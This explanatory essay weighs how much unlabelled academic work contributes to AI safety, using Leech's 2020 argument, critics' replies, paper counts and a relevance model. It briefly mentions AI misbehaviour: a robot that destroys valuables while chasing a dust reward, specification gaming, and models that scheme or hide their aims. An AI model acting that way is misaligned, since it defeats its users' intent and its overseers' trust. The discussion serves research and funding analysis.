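# How much academic research in neighbouring fields contributes to AI safety

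## The claim and why people argue about it

AI safety is research meant to keep AI systems, above all very capable ones, from causing serious harm. Some writers use the term more broadly. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) first defines it as ensuring that nothing bad comes of training or deploying a model, then narrows it to technical means of preventing large-scale harm. Much of the field is called alignment, which means getting a system to act as people intend, even once it becomes more capable than the people who oversee it.

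Explicit safety research is work that its authors present as AI safety or alignment. Far more academics work in adjacent fields, which have their own aims and venues. Their methods may be relevant to safety, but most of their work is not labelled as safety research. People disagree about how much this unlabelled work contributes to safety. Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that its contribution is at least of the same order as that of explicit safety research. Several readers replied that much less of it addresses the hard problems than he supposed.

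Formal methods, one of these adjacent fields, are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system must do (specification) and proving, rather than testing, that it does (verification). An engineer might use them to show that a lift's control program can never open the doors between floors. Verification can also apply to neural networks. For example, a researcher might prove that no change in brightness below a set limit will make an image classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

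Robustness means behaving correctly even when inputs are unusual or chosen by an adversary. One commenter on Leech's essay, who was putting AI models into hospital radiology clinics, described having to develop extra models just to check that a scan showed the right body part in the right orientation. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. For instance, a researcher might find the units in an image model that respond to wheels and trace how they contribute to the answer "car".

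### Who does explicit safety research

*The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published by Transformer, traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) around 2000, and to a few established academics, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who later brought the subject to mainstream computer scientists. The community now consists of safety teams inside companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR (which evaluates the newest models), training programmes for newcomers, and some university groups. Much of the money outside the companies comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible and took up AI risk early.

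Leech called this community's output "EA safety". He guessed that perhaps a third of it was done at universities, and he counted that third under the community rather than academia to avoid double-counting. So "the academic contribution" in this debate doesn't include all work done at universities. Russell's research centre at Berkeley, for example, is a university institute but counts as explicit safety work.

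### Neglectedness and the early figures

The argument grew out of ranking problems by their neglectedness, meaning how few people or resources a problem already has. Some funders and career advisers use neglectedness to set priorities, usually alongside the scale of the problem and how solvable it looks. They reason that returns diminish as more people work on a problem, because the easiest discoveries are made first. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has applied this idea to many causes. In *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, it notes, for example, that factory farming receives about a thousandth of the funding that global health does.

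In 2016 and 2017, AI safety had little funding and few researchers. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) put total funding for research on the risks of superintelligent machines at well under $10 million a year. In 2017 Robert Wiblin, writing for the same organisation, estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. He expected global spending on the problem to reach $9 million that year, compared with more than 100 times as much on speeding up AI development. His profile scored the problem 8 out of 12 for neglectedness.

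A 2019 figure from 80,000 Hours, less than $50 million a year, is harder to interpret. The sentence Leech quotes is about AI safety "or" work on catastrophic biological risks, so the limit could apply to each field or to both together. Leech also quotes Bostrom, who in 2016 imagined driving along a highway past hundreds of company buildings, one of which might house a publicity campaign for a razor blade, and said that any of those companies had more resources than humanity was spending on AI safety. Leech wrote that numbers like these had helped convince him that AI safety was the best thing to work on.

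The figures are now out of date because the field has grown. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022) already counted around 300 people working directly on the worst risks. *Safety Research & Resources*, a compiled wiki page that is only a rough guide, estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, more than ten times the 2017 headcount. One funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds.

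For the present question, what the early totals left out matters more than their size. Seb Farquhar published the most detailed of them in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on the AI Impacts site. He added up the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. His totals were $1.75 million for 2014, nearly all of it at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016. For 2017 he forecast $10.5 million, which he called a very loose guess. Leech quotes a total of $9.09 million from Farquhar, dated 2018. That figure is close to Wiblin's for 2017 and probably comes from a later revision of the same accounts.

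Farquhar states in his caveats that his data exclude anyone working on verification, control, auditing or transparency "for other reasons". He left them out because work in mainstream computer science is much harder to assess for relevance and its budgets are harder to find. Nobody had shown that the excluded work was small or useless. A reader who saw the total without the caveats could easily assume it covered all the work relevant to the problem.

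### Leech's five steps

Leech published his essay in July 2020, as a PhD student, which he declared as a conflict of interest. He claimed high confidence that academics made a notable contribution and low confidence in any particular estimate of it. In slightly plainer words than his, the argument runs:

1. Explicit safety research is small, even beside a single academic subfield.
2. Work on making AI more capable overlaps with work on making present systems safe.
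3. Work on making present systems safe overlaps with work on making far more advanced systems safe.
4. AI safety is therefore less neglected than the early figures imply.
5. On present trends academics will probably do more safety work over time, and in the end may dwarf the explicit community.

The first step compares headcounts. Leech found 94 people who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, the community's main technical discussion site, and knew of 37 who worked on the subject full-time. He roughly estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI. Even if only a small fraction of their work was relevant, it could rival the community's whole output, and a rough numerical model led him to think that it did.

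Leech gave robustness as an example of the overlap between capability and safety. If noise reliably breaks a system, its builders have both a safety problem and a capability problem. In the comments he added an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Suppose a company trains a house-cleaning robot on a hand-written reward for removing dust. The robot may throw out valuables because they are dusty, or rip open a couch cushion to get at the dust inside. No one would buy it, so the company has to work out how to give the robot the right goals before it has a product. Garfinkel saw this as good news because it gives firms a strong commercial reason to do some alignment work. Leech was less sure, because the alignment of weak systems might itself be weak, and solving the problem also removes an obstacle to building more capable machines.

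The argument depends most on the overlap between present and future systems, which Leech called the mid-term safety hypothesis. In its weak form, the hypothesis is that at least some work on current systems will transfer to aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the mental work that people do. This is plausible if AGI resembles current systems, and less so if it is developed in a quite different way. The very weak form is only that some current work will probably help in some way, not necessarily by direct technical transfer. Researchers might use today's AI systems to help align later ones, and work on current problems might build up the field or persuade doubters that there is a problem. Leech had found Victoria Krakovna's list of examples useful when talking to sceptical specialists. It collects cases in which AI systems followed their instructions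 literally but defeated the purpose.

The very weak form is hard to deny, but it proves little, because "some help in some way" is compatible with a contribution close to nothing. Leech recognised that if short-term and long-term safety were two separate classes of problem, and progress on one had negligible effect on the other, mainstream work would have almost no relevance however many academics did it.

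### What the critics granted and what they disputed

People mainly disagreed about how much the overlaps mattered. Hardly anyone disputed that the explicit community was small or that the overlaps existed. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gave perhaps 30% weight to Leech being roughly right about the relative contributions. He thought alignment probably needs "really focused attention", and that people trying to do something else will probably not help much with some of its core problems. Another commenter agreed with the first three steps but expected most of the related areas on Leech's list to matter little for AGI.

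As a quick check, Leech had listed nine pieces of mainstream work relevant to alignment, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what a person wants from their behaviour. Yet he judged two recent results from the community working explicitly on alignment more significant than any of the nine. Shlegeris replied that nine results from a huge field over two decades, compared with two better ones from a tiny community in about a year, did not suggest that the huge field was contributing as much. Leech answered that the nine were only examples he had happened across, and that he expected a proper search to find many more. Neither of them had made such a search, so the exchange settles little, though Shlegeris had the stronger case on the examples given.

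One critic raised a more technical objection to formal methods. These techniques show that a program meets a specification, the critic wrote, but nobody can write a formal specification for most properties people care about in AI, such as "recognising kittens" or "doesn't manipulate us". Until safety researchers supply one, formal methods can't be used to prove that a system has these properties. When another reader pointed out that Stanford and Carnegie Mellon were trying to join formal methods to AI safety, the critic softened the claim from useless to not yet useful. The same critic also used the capability overlap to argue against Leech. Most mainstream research seemed to advance capabilities at least as much as safety, so the overlap was no reason to credit that research with safety progress.

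The commenter from the radiology clinics, by contrast, thought Leech had counted too little because he left out industry. The commenter argued that every major company trying to deploy machine learning was struggling with robustness, and that there was already a paying market for solutions. On this view, much of the work at dedicated safety organisations was not neglected.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours accepted that AI safety is less neglected than it looked, but questioned whether it should therefore rank lower as a cause. Nearly every cause gets help from people working on something nearby, he observed, so AI safety should drop in rank only if it gets more of this help than other causes do. He allowed that the correction is larger for causes that look very small, so it might lower AI safety relative to climate change, but perhaps not relative to global priorities research, another tiny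 field. Todd also quoted his organisation's published method, which usually scores only direct effort and allows for background help when judging how much difference extra direct effort would make. Its example was ageing, where few people study prevention but biomedical research at large probably accounts for most of the progress. Leech's point therefore affects the ranking only if scorers allow for this help poorly.

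Leech conceded that a uniform spillover would leave the order of causes unchanged. But he held that the absolute level still matters, because people inside the field need to know what is coming in order to plan: "is a giant wave of thousands of smart people going to come?" That seems right, though it addresses a different question from Todd's. A donor choosing between AI and climate needs to compare causes, while a safety researcher choosing between two projects needs to know which of them academics will do regardless.

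Even then, the total can be large while a necessary part of safety is neglected. Another commenter distinguished parts of safety that can substitute for each other from parts that are all necessary. If two methods of supervising an AI system are substitutes, a shortage of researchers on one does no harm. Alignment and robustness are probably both required, so having many researchers on robustness does not make up for having none on alignment.

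People agreed most readily with the prediction about the future, though with an amendment. One of the commenters who doubted the present contribution strongly agreed that outsiders would do more safety work in time, provided "academia" became "academia and industry", and thought universities might never get much involved while companies did. Leech came to think that industry would be the larger contributor. Five years later, Transformer described safety research as very popular in computer science departments, but also as work that companies and non-profits increasingly did in place of universities. Both observations fit the amended prediction better than the original.

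Even so, Leech's answer to whether the larger count changes AI safety's priority was "Probably not", because he thought the field was still extremely small compared with investment in AI capabilities, and highly neglected for its importance. He worried that people like himself might announce victory too early and discourage investment. He wanted a better measure from his critics, and wrote that his model could be extremely useful if anyone could replace the headcount with "any proxy at all" for productivity on the real problem.

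## Deciding what counts, and counting it

Leech asked for any measure better than a headcount, and the obvious candidate is a count of published papers. Several groups have counted papers on AI safety, with totals ranging from 383 to about 45,000. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the groups counted as a contribution to safety, since careless counting could not explain a range this wide.

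### Four criteria

A counter can go by the authors' label, their intention, the topic of the work, or its actual use by people making AI safer.

The label is the easiest to check, because two people reading an abstract will mostly agree on whether it presents the work as AI safety or alignment. But labels depend on fashion and on where someone works. Researchers in departments where talk of very advanced AI sounds odd may avoid the label, and others may emphasise it to attract money. Even a sincere label can mislead. Stanford's Center for AI Safety would belong to the explicit community if judged by its name, but in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech used it as an example of mainstream work that happens to overlap. The centre worked on many of the topics he thought relevant without mentioning AGI or alignment.

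Intention matters because people trying to solve a problem choose different questions from people whose work only happens to be relevant to it. One commenter on Leech's essay asked how much less useful relevant work becomes when its author doesn't know that AI might pose an existential risk. The commenter wrote that the loss might be only 10%, but that 98% wouldn't be too surprising either. Papers rarely explain their authors' motives, so anyone counting them has to guess, often from the employer's name.

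Counting research by topic includes work by people who have never thought about AI catastrophe, and any test of Leech's claim has to include that work. It also includes everything else on the topic, even minor variations on old methods, and someone still has to decide where the topic ends.

Whether safety teams use the research is closest to what a funder wants to know. If a team relies on a method, it hardly matters why someone invented it. But use can take years to appear, and tracing it takes an expert who can distinguish the methods a paper depends on from those it only mentions.

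In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published a program that proves properties of small neural networks, and tested it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Their work doesn't count as AI safety research by label, or by intention if the aim has to concern very capable AI. It counts by topic, since verification is a standard safety subject. Whether it counts by use depends on whether people working on advanced AI have relied on it or on the tools that followed.

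### A dispute over verification papers

The criteria conflicted in the comments on *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Its compilers wanted to help donors assess safety organisations. They tried to include nearly all the papers and reports that such organisations had produced from 2016 to 2020, about 360 items, and found them mainly by asking the organisations and searching review articles.

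One reader, who had co-written a verification paper on the list, asked why the list left out similar work by Eric Wong and by Jeremy Cohen, both from Zico Kolter's research group. Their papers give guarantees about a network's output when someone slightly alters its input. The reader also compared two robustness papers from the same year, both with Dan Hendrycks as first author. The list included the one with co-authors from DeepMind and omitted the other, which had four times as many citations.

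The compiler who replied added the missing papers but expected to drop them at the next review because their motivation was too near-term. The compiler thought Hendrycks's work would have happened even if nobody did research for the sake of transformative AI safety. The reader answered that about half of DeepMind's papers on the list covered almost the same topics, and that some of them built on Wong's. The compiler agreed and said most of those should be dropped too.

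The reader then imagined a small group at MIRI doing verification work that other academics ignored. Those papers would probably have made the list, while Wong's work, which had helped start an active line of research, had not. The compiler agreed that the imaginary MIRI papers shouldn't qualify either, but admitted that they might be included by mistake, because MIRI would spell out the connection to transformative AI and a non-expert could mistake a weak connection for a strong one.

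The compilers used "motivation" to mean that a topic was unusually likely to lead to safety results, whatever the author personally cared about. In practice, though, much of their sorting relied on authors' affiliations. That suits a donor comparing organisations, but it is a bad way to measure what academics outside those organisations contribute. The compilers had also considered including everything relevant, which would have meant far too many papers, and following citations, which took too long for each paper found.

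Counting by affiliation can change the trend as well as the total. The list has 73 technical papers from safety organisations in 2019 and 50 in 2020, a drop of almost a third that the compilers couldn't explain. Across all organisations, the number fell only from 92 to 82. With blog posts included, the total rose from 125 items to 161.

### Which side gets the university work

Leech credits the explicit community with the work its members do at universities, and this decision can affect the answer as much as the choice of criterion. Suppose the community produces 90 useful papers a year, 30 of them at universities, and academics outside it produce another 90. Under Leech's rule, each group is credited with 90 papers. Sorting by employer instead would credit universities with 120 and the community outside universities with 60.

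Leech's rule is better for finding out what the wider field contributes without prompting, while sorting by employer is more useful to someone deciding whether a university is a good place to do safety research.

Neither rule clearly classifies people in the middle. One commenter pointed Leech to the researchers who won grants in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Many were academics with no ties to effective altruism, working in fields that might help with safety. Their grants came from a call for AI safety research, but their careers and most of their other papers were in ordinary academia.

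### Safety papers at the main conferences

A classification from 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the leading machine-learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: safety, meaning misalignment and risks from the most capable systems; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

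The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety papers. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 papers) to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers). The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS hasn't happened yet. The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains. The table gives the usual meaning of each term.

| Subdomain | Papers | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
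| Interpretability | 657 | Studying what happens inside a model |
| Alignment training | 457 | Training models to act as people intend |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Resisting inputs designed to cause errors |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Attacking a system to find its weaknesses |
| Safeguards | 199 | Filters and other barriers to misuse |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Supervising systems on tasks people can't easily check |
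| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Testing whether a model could help cause serious harm |
| Monitoring | 53 | Watching a system while it runs |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | Risks from AI systems interacting |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Models that hide their aims or mislead people |
| Agent foundations | 27 | Mathematical theory of goal-directed systems |
| Policy and governance | 26 | Rules and institutions for AI |
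| Control | 9 | Limiting harm even if a model is misaligned |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | Predicting AI progress and planning for it |
| Model organisms | 5 | Models given a flaw on purpose, for study |
| Biorisk | 3 | AI and biological weapons |
| AI welfare | 2 | Whether AI systems' interests matter morally |

The six largest subdomains account for 89% of the papers. Adversarial robustness had the most papers from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The figures for control and model organisms are low partly because the count omits rejected papers, workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where a large part of explicit safety research appears.

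Formal methods have no heading of their own. A proof that an image classifier resists small changes to its input would presumably go under adversarial robustness, if the model classed it as safety research at all. The count excludes Katz's verifier because the paper came out in 2017 at a conference on verification.

To find the organisations behind the safety papers, a further pass searched their opening pages and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model then checked each match. About 600 of some 2,300 papers had a confirmed link. The figure was 5 of 9 in 2019, and 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available in 2026.

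The boundary between academia and the community complicates these counts too. When the pass assigned each paper to one lead organisation, MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, had the most papers, at 48. Mila, a research institute in Montreal with close university ties, had 46, and Google DeepMind had 42. When any affiliation counted, Google DeepMind had 107 and OpenAI had 74. The pass also credited institutes more readily than companies, so some papers that Mila members had only co-written or mentored were counted as Mila's.

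### Broader and narrower counts

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University made its definition of AI safety research "broad by design". It counts work whose main subject is getting AI to do its intended job in real use "with minimal adverse side effects". Research on robustness, explainability, bias and verification qualifies, but most privacy research and general improvements in accuracy do not.

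ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to imitate those judgements. They kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time on test data, used them to train a classifier, and ran it over all the English-language AI articles in ETO's database. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research. Annual output of safety-related articles grew by 312% over the period. ETO treats the totals as estimates and warns that the classifier lets in some false positives.

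ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* updated the data to cover 2019–2024. Carnegie Mellon leads ETO's new table of organisations with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Eight of the top ten are academic institutions and two are companies. The ten most productive companies include Robert Bosch, a German engineering firm that makes car parts, which shows how far this definition reaches beyond the explicit community.

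Differences between the editions may not reflect changes in the research itself. Authors from American organisations appear on 30% of articles in the 2018–2023 edition and 21% in the new one, although the two periods share five of their six years. The number of these articles also seems to have fallen, from roughly 13,500 (30% of 45,000) to 11,829, although replacing 2018 with a much busier year should have raised it. ETO improved its data on authors' affiliations between editions, so much of the apparent American decline may come from changes to the database.

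At the other extreme, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) counts 383 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large indexes of mainly peer-reviewed research for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers by following references from 11 influential ones. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and found 2,783 candidates. They then removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, were too specific to one application, or didn't include a clear need for safe AI in their stated motivation, which left about one in seven.

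The largest group of papers in their survey dealt with noise and unusual data. Existential risk came up in the smallest group, which covered undesirable behaviour. They argue from this that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary engineering safety and shouldn't be defined by existential risk. The survey shows that plenty of research with a stated safety aim concerns everyday failures, but it is weaker evidence about proportions, because "robust" was a search term and the search left out the forums where the explicit community publishes much of its work.

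Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) enlarged the collection to 1,780 papers for a follow-up, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. No peer-reviewed conference was devoted solely to AI safety, so they gathered the 1,397 additional papers from 35 selected organisations and from individual researchers. This brought in much recent work that the indexes had missed. But nearly four-fifths of the collection came from sources they had already identified with safety, so it can't measure how much safety research happens elsewhere.

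Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, covered both AI safety and AI ethics, which deals more with fairness, accountability and present harms. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those matching any of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. Counting ethics as part of safety therefore roughly doubles the total.

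Roytburg and Miller also mapped co-authorship and found that 83.1% of links stayed within one camp, either safety or ethics. Still, the camps overlap, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had work that matched terms from both lists. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact is fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of that concentration comes from having a few very prolific authors.

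### Why the totals differ

| Count | Pool | Period | How a paper got in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 conference classification | 55,794 papers at 3 conferences | 2019–2026 | Language model's reading of title and abstract | 2,328 |
| ETO | English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | Classifier built on a broad definition | About 45,000 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | 2,783 candidates | To November 2023 | Stated need for safe AI, general usefulness | 383 |
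| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | The 383, plus papers from selected organisations and researchers | To July 2025 | Same exclusions | 1,780 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers at 12 conferences | 2020–2025 | Keywords, then a language model | 2,874 safety, 2,959 ethics, 609 mixed |

Much of the difference between the counts comes from the size of the pool. If 45,000 articles are 2% of AI research, ETO's pool holds over two million, around forty times as many as the three conferences accepted. Definitions explain much of the remaining difference. ETO can count a paper on gender bias in hiring software as safety research, but the conference classification would put it under ethics and fairness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would exclude a robustness paper whose only stated aim was accuracy.

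The percentages are also hard to compare. Safety's 8.3% share of papers at two conferences in 2026 is about four times ETO's 2%, but it is based on a narrower definition, a later period and a far more selective set of papers.

Verification research is especially easy to leave out of a count. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, made an early count by keyword, adjusting their searches until about 90% of a sample of results were relevant. They couldn't reach that level for verifiability, which they called "elusive", and left it out. Formal methods terms are common across computer science, so a search either misses relevant papers or returns many irrelevant ones.

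None of these counts measures how much the research is used. One could start by checking how often papers from safety organisations cite outside work, though a citation alone doesn't show that anyone relied on a result.

### Growth outside the safety organisations

The conference data seem to strongly support Leech. The number of papers linked to a listed safety organisation or funder rose from 5 to 150 between 2019 and 2026, but their share of safety papers fell from over half to 16%. This might suggest, perhaps wrongly, that people outside the explicit community now do about five-sixths of safety research.

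However, this growth is only in work that a language model can recognise as safety research from a title and abstract. Leech's claim about the present rested on work not labelled as safety research, such as a robustness paper that never mentions safety, and the model would put most of that work in the other three classes. The method therefore leaves out a lot. It found nine safety papers at three conferences in 2019, while Juric and colleagues, who searched a far wider literature by topic up to the end of that year, found at least 3,052 items, counting only those with "machine learning" among their keywords.

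Some of the growth may also be relabelling. A researcher who wrote about "robustness" in 2019 might describe similar work as "safety" in 2026, and the count would rise without any change in the research. ETO's broader measure gives some reason to suspect this. Safety made up about 2% of AI research in both the 2017–2022 edition (described in *The state of global AI safety research*) and the 2018–2023 edition, while the share at the three conferences rose from 0.3% to 1.5% between 2019 and 2023. ETO's figures are rounded and pool several years, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Relabelling can't be the whole explanation, because subjects such as dangerous-capability evaluations hardly existed in 2019.

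The conference data fit Leech's prediction of more safety work by outsiders better than they fit his estimate of the present.

Even there, 16% is a lower bound on the community's share. The search covered only listed organisations and could miss a mentor thanked in an appendix. The compilers estimated that it missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the share only to around 17 or 18%. Gaps in the list could matter more, because nobody has estimated how many safety groups it lacks. Some of the remaining papers will come from unlisted companies rather than academia.

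The same classification scored each safety paper on how centrally it dealt with safety, but not on how much the work would reduce existential risk. The compilers had found language models poor at judging this, and people sometimes disagreed with one another.

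## Weighting the count by relevance

Measuring a field's contribution to safety by counting papers or people also requires estimates of how much of its work is relevant and how much the relevant part achieves. Leech offered rough figures for both in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, using a model simple enough to check by hand.

### Leech's formula

Leech started with his estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. He then needed their relevance share, the fraction of their work that helps with the safety of very capable AI. His formula is:

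relevance share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the fraction of AI research that aims to make systems more capable.
- S is the fraction that aims to make present systems safe.
- CS is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps make present systems safe.
- SL is the fraction of work on the safety of present systems that also helps with far more advanced ones.

The first term covers capabilities research that happens to help with safety, and the second covers research aimed at the safety of present systems. Multiplying the relevance share by the number of academics gives the number of relevant academics. Leech then applied an 80% effectiveness discount, so each unit of relevant academic work counts as a fifth of a unit of explicit safety research.

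Leech put his own values for the four fractions in a linked spreadsheet. He said none of them was obvious and told readers to substitute their own before drawing conclusions. The example below uses illustrative values, not Leech's.

If there are 90,000 academics, with C = 0.8, S = 0.05, CS = 0.1 and SL = 0.1, capabilities research adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008 to the relevance share, and research on present safety adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The total is 1.3%, or 1,170 relevant people. After the discount, they are equivalent to 234 explicit safety researchers.

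The formula can be written as SL × (C × CS + S), so the result is directly proportional to SL. Lowering SL from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the result from 234 to 23, and raising it to 0.3 gives 702. The number of academics matters much less. With the other values unchanged, the low end of Leech's range gives 218 and the high end gives 268.

SL is also the hardest of the four to estimate. It depends on whether very advanced AI will resemble present systems, and on how much of today's safety work would carry over if it did. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance it will, and that a fifth of the work would then carry over, gets an SL of 0.1. Leech acknowledged that someone who thinks present and future safety are separate problems would put SL near zero.

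In the example, about 60% of the relevant work comes from capabilities research. Anyone who gives that research no credit for safety, like one of Leech's critics, can drop the first term. That leaves 450 relevant people, who count as 90 after the discount.

Leech also assumed the 80% discount rather than measuring it, and he set it high to get a lower bound on the academic contribution. He listed academia's disadvantages as paperwork, pressure to publish quickly, conformity and a strong habit of disclosing everything. He also allowed that ordinary incremental research might not get far in a field that hasn't yet settled its basic concepts. Academia also has more senior researchers who can train newcomers, more influence on policy and students, and access to government money, but he left these advantages out of the model to keep the estimate conservative.

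Even so, an 80% loss may not be high enough for a lower bound. One commenter thought a 98% loss was possible for researchers unaware of the existential risk. That would reduce the 1,170 people to 23, the same number that remthe model gives when SL is 0.01. Buck Shlegeris also questioned whether senior academics were much of an advantage. His impression was that most people doing safety research in academia had advisers who didn't have very smart thoughts on long-term alignment.

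### Which explicit researchers to count

Whether 234 is a large number depends on the size of the explicit community, and the figures Leech cited for that varied. Besides the 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum and the 37 he knew to be full-time, he gave three other figures. An annual review of the field by the writer Larks covered about 110 AI researchers who had published in 2019. An AI safety Google Group run by 80,000 Hours had 400 members, nearly all junior. AI Watch, Issa Rice's list of people in the field, had a raw count of 778, which included inactive people and people working on existential risk in general.

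The table shows the explicit community's share of the total contribution under each count, using the illustrative figures of 234 and 23 for the academics. The last row uses the rough estimate of 1,100 full-time equivalents for 2025 from the *Safety Research & Resources* wiki.

| Explicit researchers | Number | Explicit share if SL = 0.1 | Explicit share if SL = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, known to Leech | 37 | 14% | 61% |
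| Alignment Forum posters | 94 | 29% | 80% |
| Published in 2019, from Larks's review | 110 | 32% | 82% |
| 80,000 Hours Google Group | 400 | 63% | 94% |
| AI Watch, raw count | 778 | 77% | 97% |
| Estimate for 2025 | 1,100 | 82% | 98% |

The first three counts are the best comparisons for 2020, since the next two include many people who were not doing research. By those three counts, academics contribute more than the explicit community if SL is 0.1 and less if it is 0.01. Academics contribute as much as the 94 forum posters when SL is about 0.04. Leech claimed only that the academic contribution was of at least the same order as the community's, so an SL somewhat below 0.04 would still support his claim. At 0.02, for example, academics would contribute half as much as the forum posters.

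With the other inputs unchanged, the two sides would be equal in 2025 only if SL were 0.47 or if about 423,000 academics were working on AI. This comparison is unfair to academia, which has also grown since 2020. Some academics who would once have counted as outsiders also now present their work as AI safety, so they belong on the explicit side.

Even counts of people who work directly on AI risk are uncertain. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, from January 2023, adapted Leech's method and relevance figures, and added academics outside computer science. For governance and strategy alone, it estimated a mean of 151 full-time equivalents, with a 90% range of 51 to 359. The data might have missed some organisations, or counted people twice or after they had left. Since the range spans a factor of seven for a fairly visible line of work, estimates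 for academics who may not know that their work is relevant are unlikely to be precise.

### Shlegeris's estimate

Shlegeris, whose forum profile describes him as chief technology officer of Redwood Research, suggested estimating how much valuable work each side had done and calculating the discount from that, rather than guessing the discount. In his comment on Leech's essay, he guessed that the explicit community did "something like 70% of the value-weighted work", which he thought implied a discount much bigger than 80%.

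Suppose there are 100 explicit researchers and 1,170 relevant academics. If the 100 do 70% of the valuable work, the remaining 30% is worth about 43 explicit researchers (100 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7). Each relevant academic then achieves about 4% as much as an explicit researcher (43 ÷ 1,170), a discount of about 96%. With Leech's 80% discount and the same headcounts, the academics would be worth 234 explicit researchers, and the explicit community would do only 30% of the work rather than 70%. It takes five relevant academics to match one explicit researcher at the 80% discount, and about 27 at the 96% discount.

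The calculation also depends on how many academics are relevant. If SL is 0.01, only 117 are, and Shlegeris's 70% implies a discount of about 63%, lower than Leech's. We therefore can't tell from a judgement about the total value of academic work whether little of it is relevant or whether the relevant part is inefficient. This matters to funders. If little of the work is relevant, they should look for the exceptions, whereas relevant but inefficient work might improve if the researchers understood the problem better.

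Shlegeris's estimate is also closer to Leech's conclusion than it first appears. If outsiders do 30% of the valuable work, they contribute a little under half as much as the explicit community, which is the same order of magnitude. But the 70% was a quick judgement in a comment, and Shlegeris didn't list the work he had weighed. Each man had a professional stake in the side he rated more highly.

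### Leech's examples

Leech reasoned that if academics were contributing as much as his model implied, it should be possible to find mainstream results that matter for alignment. He offered these:

- AIXI (2000), a mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns by trial and error, which no real computer could run in full.
- Gödel machines (2003), programs that rewrite their own code only after proving that the change is an improvement.
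- Inverse reinforcement learning (2004–2016), which infers people's goals from what they do.
- Imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying demonstrations.
- Active learning, especially TAMER (2009), which learns from a person's ratings of its behaviour, and active reward learning (2014), in which the system chooses what to ask a person to rate.
- Empowerment (2005), a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings.
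- Adversarial training (2015), which trains a model on inputs designed to make it fail.
- Michael Wooldridge's work on how agents with different goals interact and make collective choices.

The list has eight entries. Leech and Shlegeris both spoke of nine, which fits if the two kinds of active learning count separately.

For comparison, Leech used Larks's review, which identified about 50 paper-sized pieces of work from the explicit community in 2019. Leech rated two of them above all his academic examples. One, Comprehensive AI Services, describes advanced AI as a collection of specialised services instead of a single agent. The other analyses mesa-optimisers, trained models that pursue their own goals, which may differ from the goal used in training.

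When Shlegeris pointed out how badly this comparison reflected on academia, Leech took the number of his examples as a hopeful sign, writing "if even I could come up with 9...". He agreed that weighting work by value would be better than counting people, and asked whether anyone had reviewed past contributions to alignment that way. He wanted a collection of the field's main insights but had not had time to make one.

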